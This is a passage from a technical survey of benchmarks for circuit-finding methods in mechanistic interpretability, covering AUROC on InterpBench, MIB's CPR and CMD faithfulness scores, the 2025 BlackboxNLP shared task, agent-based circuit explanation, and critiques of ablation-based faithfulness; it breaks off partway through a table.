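Most circuit-finding methods score every edge, and the user keeps the edges above some threshold. For example, in a hypothetical network with ten edges, three of which form the circuit, a method might rank those three first, third and sixth.

| Edges kept | True edges among them | Precision | Recall | False edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% | 0 of 7 |
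| Top 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% | 1 of 7 |
| Top 6 | 3 | 50% | 100% | 3 of 7 |
| All 10 | 3 | 30% | 100% | 7 of 7 |

Precision falls and recall rises as the threshold loosens, so which of two methods looks better can depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the share of false edges kept, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. The first true edge ranks above all seven false ones, the second above six and the third above four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Random scoring gives an average AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

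A method can have a high AUROC but poor precision when the circuit is a small part of the network. With 10 true edges among 1,000, a method that scores 0.95 ranks about 50 false edges above each true edge, on average.

Mueller and colleagues used this measure on the indirect-object network they trained for their benchmark. It has six layers of four heads, and its circuit is a three-step simplification of the one in GPT-2 Small: find the repeated name, pass it on, and raise the score of every other name. Their results include:

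| Method | How it scores an edge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws a random number | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | Patches the edge and measures the change in the output | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates that change from the gradient, the slope of the output at the original activation | 0.73–0.78, depending on the ablation |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs | 0.71 |
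| EAP-IG-activations | Averages it over several steps between the two activations, layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | Trains a mask that removes as many edges as possible while preserving behaviour | 0.74 |

Exact edge patching did worse than random, even though it measures directly what the attribution methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. They add that the learned mask, which considers many edges together, didn't come first either.

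Neither reason fully explains the result. Too few examples would make the ranking noisier, which should pull the score towards 0.5 rather than far below it. EAP also treats every edge separately, yet it scored well above chance. All the scores in the column come from a single network, on which random scores landed 0.06 from their expected value, so small gaps between methods mean little.

Gupta and colleagues got a different result on their 16 networks, where ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) did best. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching each edge directly and removing it if the effect is small, so it tests later edges with the earlier removals in place. EAP with integrated gradients (the "IG" in the table) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and plain EAP did much worse than both. ACDC's result gives some support to the idea that exact patching is less accurate when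 it tests edges in isolation. Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every swap test. Such small gradients would worsen plain EAP's results for a reason that has little to do with how it performs on ordinary networks.

Newer methods score close to the maximum. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on networks with known circuits and tested it on 16 others, where its median AUROC was 0.946. A second method, which needs no known circuits for training, reached 0.950. The test set excluded circuits related to those used in training, but all the networks came from the same training procedure, so the graph neural network may have learned traces of that procedure as well as general signs of a circuit. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

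### Language-model agents as circuit explainers

AUROC measures whether a method finds the right edges, but it doesn't measure whether anyone understands what the components do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for that understanding, AgenticInterpBench, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* For each of 84 InterpBench networks, an agent receives the circuit and examples of inputs and outputs, then has to explain every component and work out the task the circuit performs. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object networks because an agent might remember what researchers have published about that circuit.

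The 84 circuits have 163 components, or about two each. Khan and colleagues traced each component to the line of the program it implements, then gave it a short description and one of five role tags: mapper, aggregator, combiner, router or indicator. In the "x" counter, the MLP block is an indicator and the head is an aggregator.

Their own agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it with an intervention such as ablation or patching. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, with at most three attempts in total. It sees the list of tags only after examining every component.

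Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the written explanations. Both were also among the models being tested, so Khan and colleagues took the lower of the two scores each time. On a sample of 10 tasks, these scores agreed substantially with human ratings. The last row of the table comes from a separate test on a trained model, Llama 3 8B.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
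|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Components explained correctly in Llama 3 8B | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | not tested |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, and most failures came later, in testing. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests in a human-rated sample, but about half of its code failed to run.

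An agent can also describe the task correctly without understanding the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it performed a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31. In four, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. The component descriptions are a better test of interpretability, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

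### From built networks to trained ones

The Llama test used a circuit, found by other researchers, that adds three numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best task score on the built networks but did worst on this test, with seven of its ten explanations wrong. It often mistook a component that merely correlated with the answer for one that caused it. Ten components are a small sample, and Khan and colleagues had to work out the reference answers themselves through interventions. Still, the reversal suggests rankings on built networks may not carry over to trained ones.

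One likely reason is that components in the built networks are much easier to tell apart. Gupta and colleagues measured how often swapping a component's value changes the output. In their indirect-object network, components in the circuit changed the output in 48% to 100% of cases, and those outside the circuit did so in at most 0.1%. In GPT-2 Small, the averages were 2.8% for components in Wang and colleagues' circuit and 0.9% for the rest, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. These figures exclude the first MLP block, which changed the output almost every time. Redundancy may explain part of the difference, and the strictness term removes it from components outside the circuit during training.

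Each InterpBench network also performs only one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components, so a method has to separate the circuit for one behaviour from the rest of the model's computation. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, because the InterpBench networks have too few features to show superposition. Researchers test sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features instead.

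Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the circuit in these networks won't give faithful results in large ones. That is a reasonable presumption, but the tiny gradients show that a method can also fail because of how the networks were made. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, exact edge patching did worse than random on their built network but was among the best methods on GPT-2 Small when scored by faithfulness. A failure on a built network is therefore a reason to look for the cause before rejecting the method. A success rules out some basic errors but doesn't show that the method can handle redundancy, superposition and many tasks at once.

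## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: scoring methods that find circuits

Ordinary language models have no known circuit to compare against, so Mueller and colleagues score methods on them by faithfulness. In the circuit track of their benchmark, MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), they use a method's ranking of a model's edges to extract circuits of ten sizes, then measure how much of the model's behaviour each circuit keeps. The track also includes a side test on a network with a known circuit, where they compute AUROC.

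### Tasks, models and the hidden test set

The track has four tasks. Researchers had already studied the Mary-and-John sentences and two-digit arithmetic ("What is the sum of 13 and 25?") at length, and Mueller and colleagues added two tasks that had received little attention. One is a multiple-choice test that needs no outside knowledge. The prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour it is, and lists four colours as lettered options. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions in the same format, with an easy and a hard part.

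The four models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark includes a model on a task only if it gets at least 75% of the answers right. That leaves eleven model-task pairs, counting addition and subtraction as one task. GPT-2 Small appears only in the Mary-and-John task.

The benchmark pairs every input in all four tasks with a fixed counterfactual. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper presenting a software toolkit for circuit research, calls writing such pairs the practical bottleneck that has limited the field to a small set of standard tasks.

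Researchers develop their methods on public data and upload the results to an online leaderboard, which evaluates them on private test sets. They may upload either an importance score for every edge or nine finished circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The private sets have 586 to 1,188 questions each, except the one for the multiple-choice task, which has 50, so small differences on that task are mostly noise.

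### From one circuit to a curve

Let *m* be the average logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its counterfactual value. This is the rescaling that Zhang and Nanda use for single patches, applied to a whole circuit. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% was a plain ratio with no such baseline. With the baseline subtracted, 0 means that the circuit adds nothing to what the counterfactual input already gives.

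The size of a circuit is a weighted count of its edges:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

*N_u* is the set of dimensions in the output of component *u*, and *N_C* is the set of dimensions that the circuit keeps. An edge from *u* counts as 1 if the circuit keeps the whole output of *u* and as ½ if it keeps half the dimensions. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives a share *k*, and the benchmark uses ten values of it: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%.

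A curve of *f* against *k* still has to become a single number. Mueller and colleagues defined one for each of the two meanings of faithfulness: the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) for circuits that do the task well, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) for circuits that behave as the model does, mistakes included:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

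A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Arad and colleagues suggest using CMD when the goal is to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour, particularly an undesirable one, because a circuit that performs better than the model would misrepresent the model.

### A worked example

The benchmark approximates both areas with the trapezoidal rule. Between two neighbouring sizes, the area is the distance between them times the average of the two values. Each size therefore has a weight equal to half the distance between its two neighbours. The smallest and largest sizes have only one neighbour, so their weight is half the distance to it. The table shows these weights and the faithfulness of four invented methods.

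| Edges kept | Weight | Blank | Early | Late | Overshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
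| **CPR** | | 0.250 | 0.959 | 0.965 | 1.599 |
| **CMD** | | 0.749 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.600 |

The blank method recovers nothing until its circuit is the whole model, where *f* is 1 by definition. That one value gives it a CPR of 0.25 and lowers its CMD to about 0.75. Random rankings of the edges had CMD scores between 0.68 and 0.75 in the benchmark, hardly better than the blank method.

The late method beats the early one on both scores, even though the early method reproduces the model perfectly with 0.1% of its edges and the late method still reproduces nothing with 2%. The early method scores lower because it falls slightly short at 50%. The range from 50% to 100% of the edges accounts for half of either score, while the four smallest circuit sizes together account for 1.4%. This weighting is awkward for a field that looks for small circuits, because a person can study 1% of a model's edges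 far more easily than half of them.

The last column shows how CPR can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out components like the negative name movers can outperform the model, and CPR has no upper limit. CMD counts the same excess as an error.

### How the methods rank edges

Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for each edge on each pair of inputs. GPT-2 Small has 11,611 edges, counting the starting vectors and the final logits as nodes and each edge into a head once. Larger models have many more.

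Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all these patches on *m* together, from the gradient:

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (o_u - o'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

Here *o_u* is the output of component *u* on the original input, *o′_u* is its output on the counterfactual, and the gradient measures how *m* responds to small changes in the input of *v*. The estimate needs one run on each input and one backward pass. It assumes that *m* changes at a constant rate from the original value to the counterfactual one, which is often false.

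For example, suppose *m* equals *a* when *a* is below 1 and equals 1 otherwise. If the original value of *a* is 3 and the counterfactual value is 0, exact patching measures a drop of 1 in *m*. EAP estimates an effect of zero because the slope at 3 is zero.

EAP-IG averages the slope over several points along the path. At 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the slopes are 0, 0 and 1, which average ⅓. Multiplying this average by the distance of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

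There are separate versions for inputs and activations because there is more than one route between the two values inside a network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that neither version is the most principled extension of the original technique. EAP-IG-inputs multiplies an average slope by the total change in the activation, even though the activation may change much more in one step than in the next. Conductance, an older method, multiplies each step's slope by that step's change, but recent benchmarks have not used it.

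The information flow routes method scores edges without using gradients. An edge's score is its share of the receiving component's summed input, so the scores of all edges into a component add up to 1. An edge with a large share needn't matter for the task. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried the method on the benchmark and dropped it because its results were clearly weaker than those of EAP-IG-inputs.

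Learned-mask methods train a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, which sets the mix of the edge's original and replacement values. They are slower than attribution, but in principle they can detect when one edge can compensate for the loss of another.

### What the benchmark found

The averages below cover the eleven model-task pairs and come from the scores that Arad and colleagues list. The words in brackets name the replacement values a method used when ranking edges. NAP is EAP applied to whole components instead of edges. The last two columns show how far individual cases can differ from the average.

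| Method | Average CMD | Average CPR | CPR, Mary-and-John task, Gemma 2 | CPR, multiple choice, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | – | – | – |
| EAP (means) | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| EAP (counterfactual) | 0.08 | 0.93 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG-inputs (counterfactual) | 0.07 | 1.56 | 3.20 | 1.05 |
| EAP-IG-activations (counterfactual) | 0.09 | 1.30 | 2.07 | 0.79 |
| NAP (counterfactual) | – | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.69 |
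| NAP-IG (counterfactual) | – | 0.89 | 1.52 | 1.87 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients improve attribution patching, that edges work better than whole components, and that counterfactual values work better than other replacements. They also report good results for a learned mask.

The evidence that integrated gradients helps is strong on CPR but weak on CMD. EAP-IG-inputs had a lower (better) CMD than plain EAP in four model-task pairs, a higher one in three and the same in four. Its average CMD is better overall, but plain EAP's is slightly better if Qwen 2.5 on the Mary-and-John task is excluded, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02 and plain EAP scored 0.15.

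Exact patching was fast enough to run on only three model-task pairs. It had the highest CPR of the original methods on GPT-2 Small (2.30), but with Qwen 2.5 it scored lower than EAP-IG-inputs on the Mary-and-John task (1.21 against 1.63) and on multiple choice (0.85 against 1.16). As on the built network, measuring each edge exactly does not guarantee a good circuit.

The choice of replacement values affected CMD more than the choice between EAP and EAP-IG did. Ranking edges with means instead of counterfactual values more than doubled EAP's average CMD. Li and Janson's learned constant also did worse than counterfactual values on all three pairs where it was tried, with a CMD of 0.30 against 0.03 on GPT-2 Small. However, the benchmark always tests circuits with counterfactual values, so a method that ranks edges by their effect under means estimates something other than what the test measures.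 The comparison therefore doesn't establish that counterfactual values are better in general. *CircuitKIT* warns that switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

Rankings of whole components did badly partly because the benchmark measures a circuit's size by its edges. An attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 145 outgoing edges, about 1.2% of the total. The starting vectors, through which all information about the sentence enters, have 157. Neither fits into a circuit with 1% of the edges, and a circuit with 0.1% has room only for components in the last layer.

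That can't be the whole explanation, because small circuits hardly affect the score. NAP's CPR on Llama 3.1 was 0.26 or 0.27 on four of its five tasks, about the same as the blank method's, so even NAP's circuits with half the edges must have recovered almost nothing. A method that ranks whole components has to keep a component's harmful connections along with its useful ones, or lose both. But on the fifth task, multiple choice, the component rankings had a much higher CPR than the edge rankings, so edge rankings tend to do better, with clear exceptions.

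The benchmark computes a method's CPR and CMD on different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, explain that the benchmark's code ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which puts harmful edges last, and by absolute size for CMD, which puts strongly harmful edges early. A method that is best on both scores has therefore not found one circuit that is good in both senses. This also explains why EAP-IG-inputs can have a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the Mary-and-John task with Gemma 2. If both scores came from the same set of circuits, CMD would be at least 2.20, the distance between CPR and 1, because an average of absolute differences is at least as large as the absolute value of the average difference.

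### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran a shared task on the benchmark in 2025. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores of EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses the scores from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for a learned mask, which then trains for 1,000 steps. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores. On the private test set, the results were:

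| Method | CPR, Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 Small | CPR, Mary-and-John task, Qwen 2.5 | CPR, multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The hybrid raised the average CPR by 0.24 and did not change CMD. About three-quarters of the gain comes from GPT-2 Small. The baseline's CPR was already above 1 in all three columns, so the hybrid mostly found circuits that exceed the model by a wider margin. That matters only to someone who wants the kind of circuit CPR rewards. The parallel ensemble did considerably worse on multiple choice. Mondorf and colleagues entered only these three of the eleven pairs.

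Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed the way of building a circuit from them. Four of the team's seven members had also worked on the benchmark. The usual greedy procedure starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-ranked edges that feed the components already chosen, and then removes whatever is left unconnected. The team tried three changes.

The most interesting one deals with unstable edges. When the team computed scores on ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, and 6.5% of those in Qwen 2.5 on multiple choice, were helpful in some samples and harmful in others. The team therefore resampled the data ten times and kept an edge only if a 95% confidence interval for its score excluded zero. However, the team divided the spread between resamples by √10, although that spread is already an estimate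 of the standard error. This makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be, so the filter is more lenient than a true 95% interval would be.

The other changes were to reserve a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges and to replace the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues found that integer linear programming reached much higher totals than the greedy search, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. They infer that the problem is the edge scores rather than the search. A sum of scores also can't represent edges that matter only in combination.

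On the public test sets, the chosen combinations improved CPR in four of the six pairs and CMD in four. The largest CPR gain was from 2.27 to 2.51, for Qwen 2.5 on the Mary-and-John task. No CMD improved by more than 0.003, and Gemma 2's CMD on the same task worsened from 0.066 to 0.076. Filtering out unstable edges, tried alone on the validation data, raised CPR in all six pairs but did not suit CMD. For Qwen 2.5 on the Mary-and-John task, it raised CMD from 0.025 to 0.285, presumably because many of the weak edges it discards are needed to match the model closely.

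These gains are small compared with the differences between runs of the same baseline. When Nikankin and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Gemma 2 for the Mary-and-John task, it had a CPR of 5.62, whereas the original benchmark scores for the two versions of EAP-IG were 3.20 and 2.07. Mondorf and colleagues also could not reproduce the baseline scores precisely and advise caution about their public results.

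The remaining team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. This worked on GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24 on the Mary-and-John task, but on the same task with Qwen 2.5, the CMD was 0.57 and the CPR 0.35, not far from random.

Arad and colleagues write in their overview that all the entries did especially well, with scores better than or comparable to the strongest baselines. That isn't true of the path method's results on Qwen 2.5, or of Nikankin and colleagues' CMD of 0.45 for Llama 3.1 on multiple choice, where plain EAP scored 0.09. The overview also labels its tables "private test set", but its baseline scores for EAP-IG-inputs match those that Mondorf and colleagues list for the public one. On the private set, that baseline had a CMD of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 in the three pairs that the ensembles covered, rather than the overview's 0.03,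 0.02 and 0.08. With the private-set scores, the hybrid ensemble is slightly worse than the baseline on two pairs and slightly better on one.

Many cells in the tables are empty. No team submitted circuits for the science questions with Llama 3.1, the largest model. Arad and colleagues mention limits on memory, running time and access to hardware as possible reasons. They also note that nobody compared how much computation the methods needed. They found no overall winner, since the best method depended on the score.

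### Results from 2026

Later papers have used the benchmark's scores to evaluate new methods, sometimes on modified tasks. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) traces circuits through the geometry of the answer tokens. The method's CPR and CMD scores were comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks and four model families, so a method can reach that level without gradients.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking through training and reports far higher CPRs on an extended version of the benchmark. On one set of subject-verb agreement sentences, the method scored 8.29, compared with 0.26 for a random ranking. This means that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits moved the logit difference about eight times as far from the baseline as the complete model does. Such circuits may be useful for strengthening a behaviour, but they describe the model's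 normal behaviour poorly. The result also follows from the training, which ablates everything outside a candidate circuit and measures what remains, as a faithfulness score does.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise the weighting of circuit sizes because the stretch from 1% to 2% of the components counts as much as the stretch from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour. Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale and caps faithfulness at 1. The logarithmic scale raises the combined weight of the four smallest of the benchmark's ten sizes from 1.4% to about 39%. Because of the cap, a circuit with faithfulness above 1 scores the same as one at exactly 1, so the score can't replace CMD for someone who wants an exact match.

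Two real curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3 1.7B show the effect. Circuits built from one ranking recover part of the behaviour even at the smallest sizes, while circuits built from the other recover nothing until they include about 1% of the components, and then overshoot.

| Score (higher is better) | Early ranking | Late ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
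| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared their own method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka attribution on twelve model-task pairs from the benchmark, this time using whole components. JuntaLearner learns which sets of components do the most damage when patched together. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly through overshoot. Its curve also rose earlier, so it scored higher on the circuit recognition score that Vaidyanathan and colleagues had proposed. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24. Matryoshka attribution averaged about 0.92, which is worse than the 0.75 of a method that recovers nothing until it has the whole model.

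## Three tests of what a faithfulness score misses

CPR, CMD and the circuit recognition score all summarise the same faithfulness measurements, so any fault in those measurements affects all three. In 2026, three teams looked for such faults. One tested whether faithfulness scores are higher for the better of two circuits, another whether a model depends on a circuit that can do its task, and the third whether the circuit for one task differs from the circuits for others.

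### Choosing between circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues compared only circuits of exactly the same size, so that none could score better by keeping more of the model. Ten of their 14 tasks come from the networks Gupta and colleagues built. For the other four, researchers had already published a circuit in a trained language model: the Mary-and-John task, the greater-than task, completing Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym.

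They gave every circuit two scores:

- Faithfulness, *F*, is the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, with a minus sign so that higher is better. It uses 100 validation prompts.
- Held-out agreement, *Q*, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, including the model's mistakes. For the greater-than task, it is the share of prompts on which the circuit names a later year.

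Faithfulness misranks a pair when the circuit with the higher *F* has the lower *Q*.

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues edited the known circuits by randomly swapping between one component and three-quarters of the circuit for the same number of components from outside. *F* computed with resampled values misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on each language-model task. On the greater-than task, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampled values to 53.4% with zeros, about the rate expected from guessing. The circuit that faithfulness wrongly ranked higher scored 26 percentage points lower on *Q*, on average. But zeros did better than means when Geng and colleagues compared the published Mary-and-John circuit with its edited versions. Faithfulness misranked 33.9% of those pairs with means and 3.9% with zeros.

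Random edits may produce circuits that no researcher would have to choose between, so Geng and colleagues also ran four discovery methods 30 times per task. They cut every result to the size of the published circuit and compared circuits that came from the same method. The table shows the results for the four language-model tasks with resampled values. Edge-SP is a learned-mask method.

| Method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in *Q* when misranked |
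|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

These losses are small. Each prompt was run with three sets of replacement values, so on most of these tasks a single changed answer moves *Q* by 0.33 points. The median misranked pair differed by 0.67 points, or two answers in 300, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for counting a pair as misranked and measured *F* and *Q* on different prompts, so chance probably accounts for many of the misrankings. With zeros, faithfulness misranked 42.9% of the Edge-SP pairs, and the average loss was much larger, at nearly 12 points.

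A different formula for faithfulness doesn't solve the problem. Over the same pairs from all four methods, the misranking rate was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities.

### How ablation can favour the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit still receive input from components outside it. Ablation changes that input, so the circuit computes under conditions that don't occur in the full model.

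Suppose a component outside the circuit always outputs 1, and the circuit has room for only one of two heads. Head A multiplies that output by 4 and adds the result to the logit difference, while head B always adds 2, so head A contributes more in the full model. If the experimenter replaces the outside component's output with zero, head A contributes nothing and head B still contributes 2, so the circuit with head B gets the higher faithfulness score. If the experimenter uses the mean instead, the outside component's output stays at 1, and the circuit with head A scores higher.

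To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery methods. In each pair, *Q* differed by at least 0.5 points, and the worse circuit ranked higher on faithfulness for both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the full model's values on some of the ablated connections. They tried up to 50 selections of connections per pair and counted a success only if the same selection made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness for both sets of prompts.

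This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 in which the ablation used resampled values. The ablated connections were grouped by the component they feed into, and restoring about 5% of these groups was enough in 60 pairs. A restoration of that size typically covered one component and 17 connections.

The experiment shows that the altered inputs can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that they cause most misrankings, because Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. The same search might overturn many correct rankings too, especially between circuits with nearly the same score. The restored values can contain information that the circuit would not have computed, so the researchers offer restoration as a diagnostic, not as a better score.

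*Q* also comes from an ablated run. Geng and colleagues always measure it with resampled values, so a circuit that performs well with those values gets a high *Q* whether or not the model works the way the circuit does. When *F* uses resampled values too, this distortion affects both scores, so any disagreement between them must come from the different prompts or from the fact that one score compares whole probability distributions and the other compares answers.

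Geng and colleagues defend *Q* by pointing out that the known circuits in the ten built networks score between 97% and 100% on it, and that circuits generally score lower the more of the known circuit they lose. On the Mary-and-John task, average agreement falls from 99% for the published circuit to 48% when three-quarters of its edges have been swapped. The defence is weaker in some other cases. The published circuit for Python documentation agrees with its model on only 34% of the answers, less than the average circuit from three of the four discovery methods. In one built network, circuits that have lost three-quarters of the known edges still agree 90% of the time. Geng and colleagues therefore claim only that a circuit can score higher on faithfulness than another while reproducing the model's behaviour less well, which does not establish which circuit is the model's real mechanism.

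Researchers studying image classifiers met an earlier form of this problem. A saliency map scores each pixel by its importance to the classifier's decision, and a common test deletes the top-scoring pixels and measures the drop in accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that accuracy may drop because the deletion removed information or because it produced an image unlike anything in the training data. Its remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), trains a new classifier on the altered images before measuring accuracy.

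Retraining is not a good option for circuits, because it would change the network that the circuit should explain. It is only a partial solution for images. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, often improved the ROAR scores of saliency maps by processing them in ways that could not add information about the classifier. They attribute this to a bias towards blurry maps. ROAR also has trouble when several inputs carry the same information, since accuracy may not drop until the test has removed them all.

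### When other components compensate

When a network has redundant parts, a circuit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. In a toy network, for example, a main head might add 4 to the logit difference, while a backup head adds 4 only when the main head is inactive.

| Heads left working | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both | 4 |
| Main only | 4 |
| Backup only | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

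A circuit with only the main head has a faithfulness of 1, yet the network performs just as well without it. The same is true of a circuit with only the backup head, although that head normally does nothing. Only the two heads together are both sufficient and necessary.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw seems to have made no difference. One solution is to hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and then ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw.

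Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the same idea to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. When they patched the name mover heads and let everything else respond, the effect on the logit difference was 0.14. Patching the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74, so the backups looked far more important. They then held later components at their original values to stop them from compensating. The effect became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

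Their measure of necessity, which they call kill, lets the other components compensate. The formula uses the same symbols as the benchmark's faithfulness score, except that in ∅ only the candidate components have their counterfactual values:

$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Kill equals 1 minus the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, so the circuit's own faithfulness doesn't determine it. A kill of 0 means the model does equally well without the circuit, and a kill of 1 means removing the circuit does as much damage as removing all the candidates. In the toy network, kill is 0 for either head alone and 1 for the pair.

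A high kill score may only mean that the circuit contains something the model needs for everything. On the Mary-and-John task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small was enough to wipe out every task. Their net score therefore subtracts the average damage to a set *T* of other tasks:

$$\text{net}(C) = \min\{1, \text{kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T}\max\{0, \text{kill}_j(C)\}$$

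If removing a circuit destroys 90% of performance on its own task and an average of 30% on the others, its net score is 0.6. With the two limits, damage beyond the full effect earns no extra credit, and an improvement on one task can't cancel damage to another.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks: Mary-and-John sentences, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence of words, and remembering which object is in which box. Only attention heads were candidates. The table shows the circuit recognition score averaged over the 15 model-task pairs, computed separately from faithfulness, kill and net. "Signed" rankings put harmful heads last.

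| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net in any pair |
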